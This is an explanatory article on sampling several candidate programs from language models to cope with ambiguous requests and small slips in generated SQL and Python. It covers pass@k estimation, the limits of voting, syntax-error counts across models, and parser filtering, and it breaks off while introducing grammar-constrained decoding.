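# Generating several candidate programs to handle ambiguous requests and small errors in code written by language models

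## Why a single generated program can fail, and how several are produced

Large language models can turn a request in ordinary words into a computer program, such as a short Python function or a query that fetches data from a database (a task known as text-to-SQL). A single generated program can fail because the request has more than one reasonable meaning, because a small mistake such as a misspelled name breaks an otherwise correct program, or because the task is too hard for the model. A common remedy is to have the model generate several complete programs for the same request, called candidates, and then to pick one from this candidate pool. How much this helps depends on the cause of the failure, how the candidates are generated, and who or what chooses among them.

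### Token-by-token generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given everything written so far, the request included, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate rule then chooses one token, the text grows by that token, and the computation starts again. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole text of T tokens as a product:

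P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A high value means that the text is typical of the model's training data, but the text can still be wrong, because no term in the formula depends on facts about the world, such as whether a column of that name exists.

The product also shows how a small mistake can enter a program. At each step, every token has some probability, however absurd it would be there. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, a system that drew from the full distribution would then almost certainly pick at least one of them, and everything after it would build on the mistake. A reader can overlook one odd word in prose, but one wrong token in a database query will usually make it fail.

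### One request, five queries

SQL is the standard language for questioning databases. A database keeps its data in tables with named columns, and its schema is the set of those names together with the links between tables. A text-to-SQL model receives the schema along with the user's question. Take a school database with this table, called `students`:

| student_number | admission_number | name |
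|---|---|---|
| 101 | A-2207 | Ana Ruiz |
| 102 | A-2214 | Ben Cole |

A user asks: "List the ids of all students." (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, use this question in AmbiQT, their benchmark of questions with two correct queries.) No column has the name "id", and two columns would serve:

```sql
SELECT student_number FROM students
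SELECT admission_number FROM students
```

Each query follows one reading of the request, that is, one reasonable interpretation that calls for a program with different behaviour. Both run, both return identifiers, and the two lists have nothing in common. Now consider two queries with a slip, a small local error in a program that otherwise follows a reading correctly:

```sql
SELECT studnet_number FROM students
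SELECT student_number admission_number FROM students
```

The database rejects the misspelled column at once. The other query should have returned both numbers and lacks a comma. It is the more treacherous of the pair, because SQL treats a second name after a column as a new label for that column. The query runs without complaint and returns the student numbers under the heading "admission_number". Finally, a query can misunderstand the task:

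```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
```

This is flawless SQL, and it answers a question about how many students there are. Correcting its spelling or punctuation would not help.

People may not notice that their requests are ambiguous. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives an example from medical records: "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" The age could be the patient's age now or the age at diagnosis. Estimates of how common such requests are vary widely with the definition of ambiguity. Bhaskar and colleagues cite one study that found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries, and another that judged up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database to be underspecified.

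According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), ambiguous requirements make the repeated outputs of a single model vary more, so that variation can serve as a sign of ambiguity. But outputs also vary when the model is unstable, even if the request is clear. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi separate the two causes by having the model first write several readings of a question and then several queries for each reading. They count differences between the readings as ambiguity and differences among the answers to one reading as instability. They recommend asking the user for clarification when ambiguity is high and having a person review the output when instability is high. When they split questions at the median of each score, the quarter of questions that scored high on both contained 51% of the errors.

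The method measures only how much the model's outputs vary. If a model wrote the same wrong query every time, it would score low on both measures, and the system would answer automatically. Tasks that the model cannot solve therefore need their own category, separate from ambiguity and small errors.

Recent evidence suggests that small coding errors are no longer the main problem in database work. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 ambiguous questions over real databases and breaks down the errors of three models. One model, qwen3-coder-480b, gave invalid output on 18% of tasks, but for all three, the two largest groups of errors were queries that ran but matched a reading the user did not intend, and queries that ran but matched no accepted reading.

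### From a distribution to a candidate pool

A decoding method is the rule for choosing each token. **Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step. It returns the same program each time for a given prompt, so it cannot produce a pool of candidates. It also does not always find the most probable program, because the most probable first token can lead to an improbable continuation.

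**Sampling** draws the next token at random, each token in proportion to its probability. Running the model again gives another draw, and repeated runs build up a pool of candidates, none of which depends on the others. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the odds beforehand: it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after `SELECT` the model gives 0.90 to `student_number`, 0.09 to `admission_number` and 0.01 to a misspelling (treating each name as a single token, for simplicity). The temperature then has this effect:

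| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `student_number` | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.703 |
| `admission_number` | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| misspelled name | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.074 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the neglected reading about two and a half times as likely and the slip more than seven times as likely. Temperature adjusts a token's probability regardless of whether the token leads to a valid reading or an error. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the setting changes only how aggressively decoding explores the model's existing distribution, not what the model has learned.

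The right amount of exploration depends on how many candidates can be generated. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that for a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when a single candidate had to be correct and 0.8 when at least one of 100 had to be. The share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates is correct is called pass@k.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, usually between 0.90 and 0.95. For the probabilities in the middle column of the table, a threshold of 0.95 keeps both correct column names and removes the misspelling. A threshold of 0.90 also removes the column name for the second reading.

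The invented numbers are, if anything, too favorable to sampling. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained for text-to-SQL, to give a single token a probability above 0.99. In one of their examples, all five samples were the same query. Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity*, trace the problem to the exact step where the queries for different readings diverge. "Show German books" may refer to German authors or to German publishers, and the two queries diverge at the name of the table to be joined to the books table. If the model gives one name nearly all the probability at that step, sampling will rarely produce the other reading, however reasonable a person would find it.

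**Beam search** involves no chance. It keeps a fixed number (the beam width) of the most probable unfinished programs, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results until the programs are complete. It searches further ahead than greedy decoding and returns several distinct strings from one run, but these may be versions of the same program. In the student example, a beam of width two first holds both readings, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09. Suppose the model then ends a query with probability 0.8 and adds a semicolon with probability 0.2. The two versions of the student-number query now have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18, while the more probable version of the admission-number query has 0.072, so beam search returns the student-number query twice, with and without a semicolon. Jiang and colleagues describe this behaviour in practice, and list trailing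 semicolons and changes in the order of joins among the unhelpful variants. Small errors can also take up places in the beam. For a question about the names of high-school students, where the schema offered `full_name` and `given_name`, one of the five outputs that Bhaskar and colleagues show from T5-3B used a column called `giving_name`, which did not exist.

**List prompting** changes the request but not the decoding method. The user, or the software in between, asks the model to write several different answers in one reply. Bhaskar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its five best queries in a structured format and included one worked example. Repeated sampling draws each answer independently, whereas in list prompting the model computes each later answer from text that includes the earlier ones. After writing the student-number query, the model can give a lower probability to repeating it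 and a higher probability to the admission-number query.

This depends on the model following the instruction. OpenAI's Codex, an older model for code, usually did not keep to the requested number or format, so Bhaskar and colleagues went back to calling it repeatedly at a temperature of 0.6. ChatGPT kept to the format, but its queries could differ without covering the different meanings of the request. For one question about the names of documents, where `file_name` and `record_name` were both correct, all five of its queries chose `record_name` and differed mainly in how they joined the tables.

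### What extra candidates can supply

Generating more candidates helps most clearly with small errors. If a model usually spells `student_number` correctly, another attempt will probably do so, and the database returns an error when it tries to run the misspelled version. The missing comma is harder to catch because that query runs. Catching it requires comparing the query's output with that of other candidates, or with what the user wanted.

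When a task is beyond the model's ability, further attempts mostly fail too. The correct program still has some probability, since every token does, but it may be so small that no practical number of attempts would produce it. These failures differ from small errors only in degree, and the boundary between them depends on the model and the number of attempts.

Ambiguity remains even when the pool of candidates is complete. Suppose the pool contains both the student-number and the admission-number query. Both are free of errors, so running them cannot eliminate either. Returning the more frequent query would select the column the model uses more often, but this user may want the other. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system cannot resolve such a question for the user, and that the practical aim is to keep every plausible reading among the candidates so that the user, or a later step,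 can choose.

An organisation's rules may supply the missing information without a conversation, for example by specifying which number counts as the id, and a system built for a single database can learn such defaults from past queries. Sometimes one query can serve several readings. With its comma restored, the query for both columns includes whichever answer the user wanted. Hu and colleagues score extra columns of this kind as correct. This works only where the readings differ in what to display, and the user still has to choose between the answers after seeing the result.

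When Hu and colleagues supplied the intended reading, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol wrote a correct query for 74.6% of tasks. When the model had to discover the ambiguities itself and ask a simulated user about them, the figure fell to 51.8%. The simulated user knew the intended reading, so most of the drop probably comes from choices that the model never offered or offered badly. The model failed about a quarter of tasks even when given the intended reading, and those failures must come from slips or inability.

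### The recurring test beds

Most experiments on candidate pools use a few public benchmarks or variants of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built one of these, *Spider*, with eleven students. It has 10,181 questions on 200 databases. The students deliberately left out ambiguous questions, such as a request for the "most popular" class, since popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. They also spelled out abbreviated column names. Spider is therefore poorly suited to measuring gains from covering several interpretations, unless researchers first alter it, as Bhaskar and colleagues did to make AmbiQT.

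*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 larger and messier databases. Its main score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the returned query gives the same result as the reference query. This score is reliable only if the reference is correct and is the only correct answer, and either condition can fail. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited 498 examples from BIRD and found errors in 52.8% of them. In 78 examples, the question was ambiguous or the expected output was unclear. A similar question elsewhere in BIRD is which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, with no indication of whether to return a name or an ID number. A system that chooses a different reading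 from the reference is marked wrong, so small differences in BIRD scores deserve some suspicion.

HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each giving a function's first line and a short description of what it should do. A candidate program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that the added tests lowered almost all scores, so some programs that had passed were wrong.

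*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short tasks with three tests each. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as one that asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle", so Austin and colleagues checked and edited a subset of 426 by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the same model solved 63% with the original wording and 79% after editing. The editing also repaired odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so ambiguity does not explain the whole difference, but a good part of the model's apparent failures came from flaws in the problems.

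## What probability theory says extra attempts can recover

Suppose a model writes a correct program for a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives single-attempt success rates for the 12-billion-parameter Codex on three HumanEval tasks. The rate was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string whose letters an encoder had rotated in groups of three. The formula then gives:

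| Success per attempt | pass@5 | pass@100 | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.999% | almost 100% | 1 |
| 0.17 | 60.6% | almost 100% | 13 |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 39.4% | 460 |

For small p, a 90% chance of success takes about 2.3/p attempts, so halving p doubles the bill.

### Estimating pass@k from a finite pool

In practice p is unknown. A researcher could generate k programs per task and check whether any passes the tests, but that yields a single yes or no for each task, and the score would swing from run to run. Codex's developers instead generated a larger number n of programs (200 per task), counted the c correct ones, and computed

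1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. With 20 programs, 4 of them correct, there are 15,504 groups of five, and 4,368 of these contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 4,368/15,504, or 71.8%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any five of the 20 programs, picked without looking at the results, are five independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The fraction of all possible groups of five in which every program fails therefore also has an expected value of (1 − p)^5.

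Putting the observed success rate, 4/20, straight into the first formula gives 67.2%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and we generate two programs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The pool contains no, one or two correct programs with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% respectively, an average of 62.5%, while the unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, an average of 75%. According to the Codex paper, the shortcut's error does not quite disappear even when n is more than five times k.

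An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise for any one task. Four successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true p from about 8% to 42% (a 95% interval), and so with a pass@5 from about 34% to 93%. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall score more precise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of the underlying success probability and an interval around it, and declaring no winner between two models whose intervals overlap.

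### Two readings and a random slip

When a request is ambiguous, whether a program is correct depends on which reading the user has in mind. Under the definition in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, a request is ambiguous if two readings of it call for different outputs on at least one input. One of the paper's examples asks for a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that drops every repeated number returns [1, 3, 5], and a program that keeps the first copy returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Given [1, 2, 3], both programs return the list unchanged.

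Programs that give the same outputs on the inputs tried form a behaviour class. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution over programs, which also gives each behaviour class a probability. For example, suppose each attempt follows reading A of an ambiguous request with probability 0.95 and reading B with probability 0.05. Suppose also that each attempt contains a slip with probability 0.1, whichever reading it follows, and that the language model makes no other mistakes. One attempt is then a correct program for A with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and for B with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

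| Attempts | Every attempt has a slip | Correct program for A in the pool | Correct program for B in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.99% | 20.6% |
| 20 | practically never | practically always | 60.2% |
| 50 | practically never | practically always | about 90% |

All five attempts contain slips in only one of 100,000 cases, so extra attempts easily overcome random slips. They are much less likely to recover the neglected reading, B, and reducing slips hardly helps. If the model never slipped, five attempts would contain a correct program for B 22.6% of the time instead of 20.6%. Doubling the probability of reading B to 0.10, with the slips left in, would raise the figure from 20.6% to 37.6%.

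Whether the candidates serve every user also depends on the rarer reading. Interpretation coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which every accepted reading appears among the candidates. In this model, five attempts include correct programs for both readings 20.6% of the time. This is the same as the rate for B alone after rounding, because A is almost never missing. If the readings were split evenly, five attempts would cover both in 90% of cases. The split affects coverage far more than small coding errors do. Tests on questions with two correct queries have found a strong skew towards one reading.

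A skewed model can also make the ambiguity hard to detect. In 77% of pools of five, every attempt follows reading A, so any disagreement among the programs comes from slips. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which all samples fall into one behaviour class. It is then impossible to tell from the samples alone whether the request had one meaning or the model kept following one of several.

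A higher temperature can still make a correct program for reading B more likely, despite the extra slips. If a single token determines the reading, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the odds of A to B from 95:5 to about 81:19. Each attempt is then more likely than before to be a correct program for B, unless the slip rate rises above 76%. Each attempt is also less likely to be a correct program for A, which matters when generating a single answer but hardly matters in a large pool.

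### The same average score, different gains

Benchmarks report averages over many tasks, and an average single-attempt score does not determine what more attempts will add. Here are three invented benchmarks on which a model scores 45% with one attempt:

| Success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 on every task | 45% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.855 on half the tasks, 0.045 on the rest | 45% | 60.3% | 95% |
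| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row applies the two-reading model to a benchmark whose hidden reference answer follows reading A for half the tasks and reading B for the other half. Fifty attempts in this row achieve as much as five do when every task is equally hard. In the bottom row, the language model either nearly always succeeds or never succeeds on each task, so extra attempts only make up for occasional failures on the tasks it can solve.

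For a given average success rate per attempt, uneven difficulty across tasks can only lower pass@k. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this with Jensen's inequality in *When More Sampling Hurts*. If a task's chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. For two or more attempts, the graph of this function against p curves upwards, so the average failure probability across unequal tasks is higher than the failure probability of a task with the average p. Predicting pass@k for every k requires the full distribution of p, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a formula that averages (1 − p)^k over that distribution.

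If p, the chance that one attempt solves a task, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, for instance, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Reducing it to 1% takes 99 attempts, whereas seven would be enough if every task had p = 0.5. Although each extra attempt multiplies the failure probability on a single task by the same factor, halving the failure rate across the benchmark takes roughly twice as many attempts, because the unsolved tasks are increasingly those with very small p.

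Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns when they tested the Pythia family of models on 128 maths problems. The failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, on each problem, but only as a power of k when averaged across problems. They proved that the slower pattern appears when the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, follows a power law near zero. A small group of nearly impossible tasks can therefore determine the average failure rate when k is large. The proof holds whatever the reason p is small. A task may be too hard for the model, or its reference solution may follow an interpretation of the request that the model rarely chooses, and the two cases look the same in the score.

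### Why voting can get worse as the pool grows

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one program in the pool is correct. A user who receives only one program needs a way to choose it. A common method, execution voting, runs all the candidates and returns one from the largest behaviour class. Suppose there are no slips, and the user's intended reading has a probability of 40% and its rival 60%.

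| Attempts | Intended reading is in the pool | Intended reading wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 31.7% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 15.4% |

The proof is short. Let p be the probability of the intended reading, start with an odd number of votes, 2m + 1, and add two more. The result can change only if a single vote had decided it. A losing side with m votes now wins if both new votes go its way, and a winning side with m + 1 votes now loses if both go against it. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives the change in the intended reading's chance of winning:

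C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.4, going from one vote to three changes the chance by 1 × 0.24 × (−0.2) = −0.048, which is the drop from 40% to 35.2% in the table. Every further pair of votes lowers the chance again. This result is part of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which is better known for showing that a large jury is almost certain to be right when each voter is right more than half the time.

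With more than two possible answers, the vote converges on the most common one, even if its probability is less than half. Bay and Yearick conclude that when the correct answer is possible but not the most common, voting accuracy falls towards 0 as the pool grows, while pass@k rises towards 1.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, tested two models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For both models, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar effect for a model that judged work instead of writing code. The judge was usually wrong on a fifth of its decisions, and on those its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The final zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because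 the same nine runs determined which decisions belonged to that group, but the decline before it is what the formula predicts.

When a benchmark mixes easy and hard requests, gains on the easy ones can at first hide the decline on the hard ones. If each attempt has a 0.9 probability of following the intended reading on half the requests and 0.4 on the others, voting is right 65% of the time with one attempt, 66.2% with three, 65.4% with five and 57.7% with 25. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports such a rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice physics questions, and attributes it to this kind of mixture.

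Unevenness across tasks can help voting even while it hurts coverage. The benchmarks with a 45% average show this if all wrong programs for a task behave alike. Where every task has p = 0.45, voting among five attempts lowers the score to 40.7%. Where half the tasks have p = 0.9 and the rest have 0, voting raises it to 49.6%. The first benchmark does worse after voting even though its pass@5 is much higher. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two attempts per task, scored against known answers, are enough to detect part of this difference. They separate the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts, which puts limits on how much voting can gain.

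Small errors do less damage to a vote than a rival reading of the request does, provided that the errors lead to different outputs. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of producing the correct program and a 5% chance of making each of twelve errors, all with different wrong outputs. The correct program will win the vote in a large pool, even though 60% of attempts are wrong. Bay and Yearick found a similar pattern when a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of the MATH-500 problems. The correct answer had an outright majority on 20% of the problems, was the most common answer on 45%, and turned up at least once on 88%.

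Wrong answers do not always differ from one another, though. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. If a model's reasoning leads to the same wrong join every time, the resulting programs can win a vote, just as programs based on a rival reading of the request can.

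Voting is a sensible default for ambiguous requests when the model's most likely reading is the one most users want. Suppose the model gives one of two readings a probability of 60%, and 60% of users want that reading. One random attempt satisfies 52% of users, a vote among five satisfies 53.7%, and a very large vote approaches 60%, though it almost never satisfies the users who want the other reading. If only 40% of users want the model's more likely reading, satisfaction starts at 48% with one attempt and falls towards 40% as the vote grows. The candidate programs alone don't show which reading most users want.

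### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume independent attempts from a fixed prompt, and ordinary repeated sampling comes close to that. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions and found that a problem's success rate varied between them barely more than chance would explain. Liu lists possible exceptions, including feedback from one call to the next and hidden state that a server reuses between calls. The calculations still hold if each call independently picks a random wording of the prompt, with p as the success rate averaged over wordings. But if the software picks one random wording for the whole pool, an unlucky choice affects every candidate.

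The assumption about slips is less likely to hold. Reading B may need an extra table and a harder join. If half the attempts at B contained a slip instead of a tenth, a 90% chance of a correct program for B would take 91 attempts instead of about 50. Slips may also be systematic. If a model invented the same column name in every attempt at one request in ten, and never slipped on the others, its slip rate would still be 10%, but five attempts would all fail on 10% of requests instead of 0.001%. The quick recovery in the two-reading model applies only to slips that another attempt might avoid.

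The formula does not apply to beam search, because repeating the same search cannot recover a correct program for reading B that the first run missed. The number of ways to write each reading also matters, because near-copies of one program can fill the beam, as *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) observes. Suppose each reading can be written in ten equally likely ways. Each version of A then has a probability of 9.5% and each version of B 0.5%, so the five most probable programs all follow A. But if A had 20 versions and B only one, the B program, at 5%, would outrank every version of A, at 4.75% each. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) combines beam search with random sampling so that no string appears twice, but two spellings of one query still count as different strings.

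Several answers written in one response are not independent either, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes this as the main advantage of the approach. Suppose that after writing a program for A, the model writes one for B next with probability 0.6. Ignoring slips, a list of two then includes B 62% of the time, compared with 9.75% for two independent attempts. In a simple path-finding experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), independent sampling levelled off at 11 distinct paths, while lists written in one response kept yielding new ones.

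The same dependence can weaken the protection against small errors. If the model misspells a column name in the first query, it can copy the misspelling into the second. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) points out that a reasoning model produces one chain of thought and then lists all its answers, so a misunderstanding in that chain could affect the whole list. The unbiased estimator is also no longer reliable, because the first five answers in a list of 20 are not interchangeable with any other five. Measuring the success rate for lists of five therefore requires generating lists of that length and counting how many succeed.

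## Counts of syntax errors in generated code, and what removes them

Research on how often models make small errors in code has mostly counted syntax errors, because they are the easiest to count. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the programming language. A parser, the software that splits code into the parts the grammar allows, finds these errors automatically. Code that does not parse cannot run, whatever the user meant.

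A count of syntax errors misses many small mistakes. Both faulty queries in the student example pass an SQL parser, because the grammar accepts `studnet_number` as a name and allows one name to follow another. In Python, a misspelled variable usually causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Some studies therefore count every program that fails to run, which gives higher figures than a parser would.

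### Counts from 2021 to 2024

Most published counts describe models that few people would now choose for writing code, so they are mainly of historical interest. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs for each of 500 MBPP tasks from models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters, and sorted the failures by type. Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time, and both syntax errors and crashes became much rarer as the models grew. Only about one in six of the largest model's programs was correct. Over 63% of its failures ran but failed the tests, so more than half of all its programs ran and gave a wrong answer.

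Training could matter more than model size in reducing syntax errors. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and checked whether Python could load each generated solution. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters and two worked examples in its prompt, made syntax errors in about 59% of its solutions to the introductory problems. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters and extra training on APPS problems, made them in about 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that separate models for repairing syntax might soon be unnecessary. But GPT-Neo solved only 3.9% of the introductory problems, so for each correct program it wrote more than 20 that parsed but were wrong.

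Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code*, generated ten programs per HumanEval problem with models of various sizes, and again found that larger models made fewer syntax errors. The 16-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono had a syntax error rate of 6% and a pass@1 of only 29%.

Syntax error rates also depend on the programming language. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) compared Python with Go, which is less common in training data, using three models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. On average, 6% of the Python programs and 25% of the Go programs had syntax errors. The gap was widest for WizardCoder-1B, which made 36 syntax errors in Python and 1,031 in Go, in roughly 3,300 attempts at HumanEval problems in each language.

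Some errors in these counts come from text that the model adds around the code. When Ugare and colleagues asked Gemma2-2B for SQL queries, none of its answers ran, largely because it put formatting marks around the query. After a script extracted the queries, 77.6% ran. The researchers also asked Llama-2-7B-chat for JSON, a format for structured data, and 98 of its 100 answers were invalid, mostly because the model added sentences before or after the data. A reported error rate therefore depends partly on how well the software extracts the code from the answer.

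### Counts from 2026

*BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) used 125 problems from HumanEval and 125 from MBPP, extracted the code from each answer and ran it through Python's own parser. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made no syntax errors in 250 programs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. The model still failed 44% of the HumanEval problems and 29% of the MBPP problems.

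Syntax errors came back when Kuiper and Bagheri converted Llama into a diffusion model. Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and can fill in several at once, keeping the tokens with the highest probabilities. The converted model's programs failed to parse on 28.0% of the HumanEval problems and 8.8% of the MBPP problems. The published examples are simple mistakes: a doubled `def`, a missing closing parenthesis, a round bracket closed with a square one, and a repeated `for`. Tokens chosen at the same step can each be plausible but incompatible with one another, though Kuiper and Bagheri caution that their counts do not prove this is the cause. Syntax errors cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, because on MBPP the conversion lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, about three times the share of programs that failed to parse.

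Models still make more errors in less common languages. Cypher is a query language for graph databases, which store items and the links between them. In *CypherGuard*, Chen and Ozsoy (2026) gave gpt-5.4-mini 2,348 questions with the schema of the relevant graph and no examples. Of its Cypher queries, 63.4% returned the right result, 30.1% ran but returned a wrong result, and 6.5% failed to run. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The graph stores each relation twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts every partner country twice. Such a query follows the grammar and the schema, and the number it returns doesn't look wrong.

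Current systems still produce some broken output. The 18% rate of invalid output from qwen3-coder-480b on the ARCS benchmark also dates from 2026. In ordinary Python written from left to right, though, most failures are no longer syntax errors.

### Discarding and drawing again

The simplest remedy is to parse each program as it arrives, throw it away if it fails, and draw another. Suppose a share s of programs fail to parse, independently of one another. The process always takes one draw, and with probability s it starts afresh, so the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + sE. This gives

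E = 1/(1 − s)

At the 6% syntax error rate for Python in the study by Ugare and colleagues, it takes 1.06 draws on average to get a syntactically valid program. At the 25% rate for Go, it takes 1.33. Checking the syntax takes very little compute compared with generating the program, so almost all the added compute goes to the extra draws.

If a share c of all programs is correct and the error rate s is the same on every task, discarding the broken programs raises the correct share from c to c/(1 − s). The table shows the result for several of the measured error rates. For Cypher, "broken" means that the query did not run, which covers more than failures to parse.

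| Model and task | Broken | Correct | Draws per usable program | Correct after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, introductory APPS problems | 59% | 0.2% | 2.44 | 0.5% |
| WizardCoder-1B, HumanEval in Go | 31% | 9.3% | 1.45 | 13.5% |
| Llama converted to diffusion, HumanEval | 28% | 28% | 1.39 | 38.9% |
| CodeGen-Mono 16B, HumanEval | 6% | 29% | 1.06 | 30.9% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Cypher | 6.5% | 63.4% | 1.07 | 67.8% |
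| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 0% | 56% | 1.00 | 56% |

A parser filter can help much only when a model generates many broken programs and a fair number of correct ones. GPT-3 would have solved almost nothing even with a perfect parser filter.

The last two columns assume that errors are spread evenly across tasks, which an average rate cannot show. If the 25% comes from half the tasks having no errors and the other half having an error rate of 50%, the average is 1.5 draws per task instead of 1.33. If the model instead makes an error every time on a quarter of the tasks and never on the rest, the loop never ends on that quarter. Readers could distinguish these cases only if a study published the error rate for each task. A benchmark score computed after filtering has the same limitation, since every returned program can parse even when a quarter of users receive no program.

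*Extending Confidence-Based Text2Cypher with Grammar and Schema Aware Filtering* (2026) describes a system that samples several Cypher queries, removes the ungrammatical ones and combines the rest. Checking against the full grammar removed more invalid queries than a set of simple rules did, but it also left more questions with no query. Also checking the direction of links against the schema improved the answers but left even fewer candidates. If each query independently had a 25% chance of being invalid, all five queries in a pool would be invalid for only about one question in a thousand. Frequent empty pools therefore suggest that errors cluster on particular questions, although the system had already removed some queries based on confidence.

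A parser filter does not help with a neglected reading of an ambiguous request, and it can make that reading slightly rarer. In the earlier model, 95% of attempts follow reading A and 5% follow reading B. Suppose that every slip breaks the syntax. If both readings have the same slip rate, the surviving programs are still split 95 to 5. But if B needs a harder query, and half of its attempts break compared with a tenth of A's, B's share of the survivors falls to 2.8%.

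### Masking tokens that the grammar forbids

A second remedy prevents the error during decoding. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a grammatical program and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Ugare and colleagues do this in four steps:

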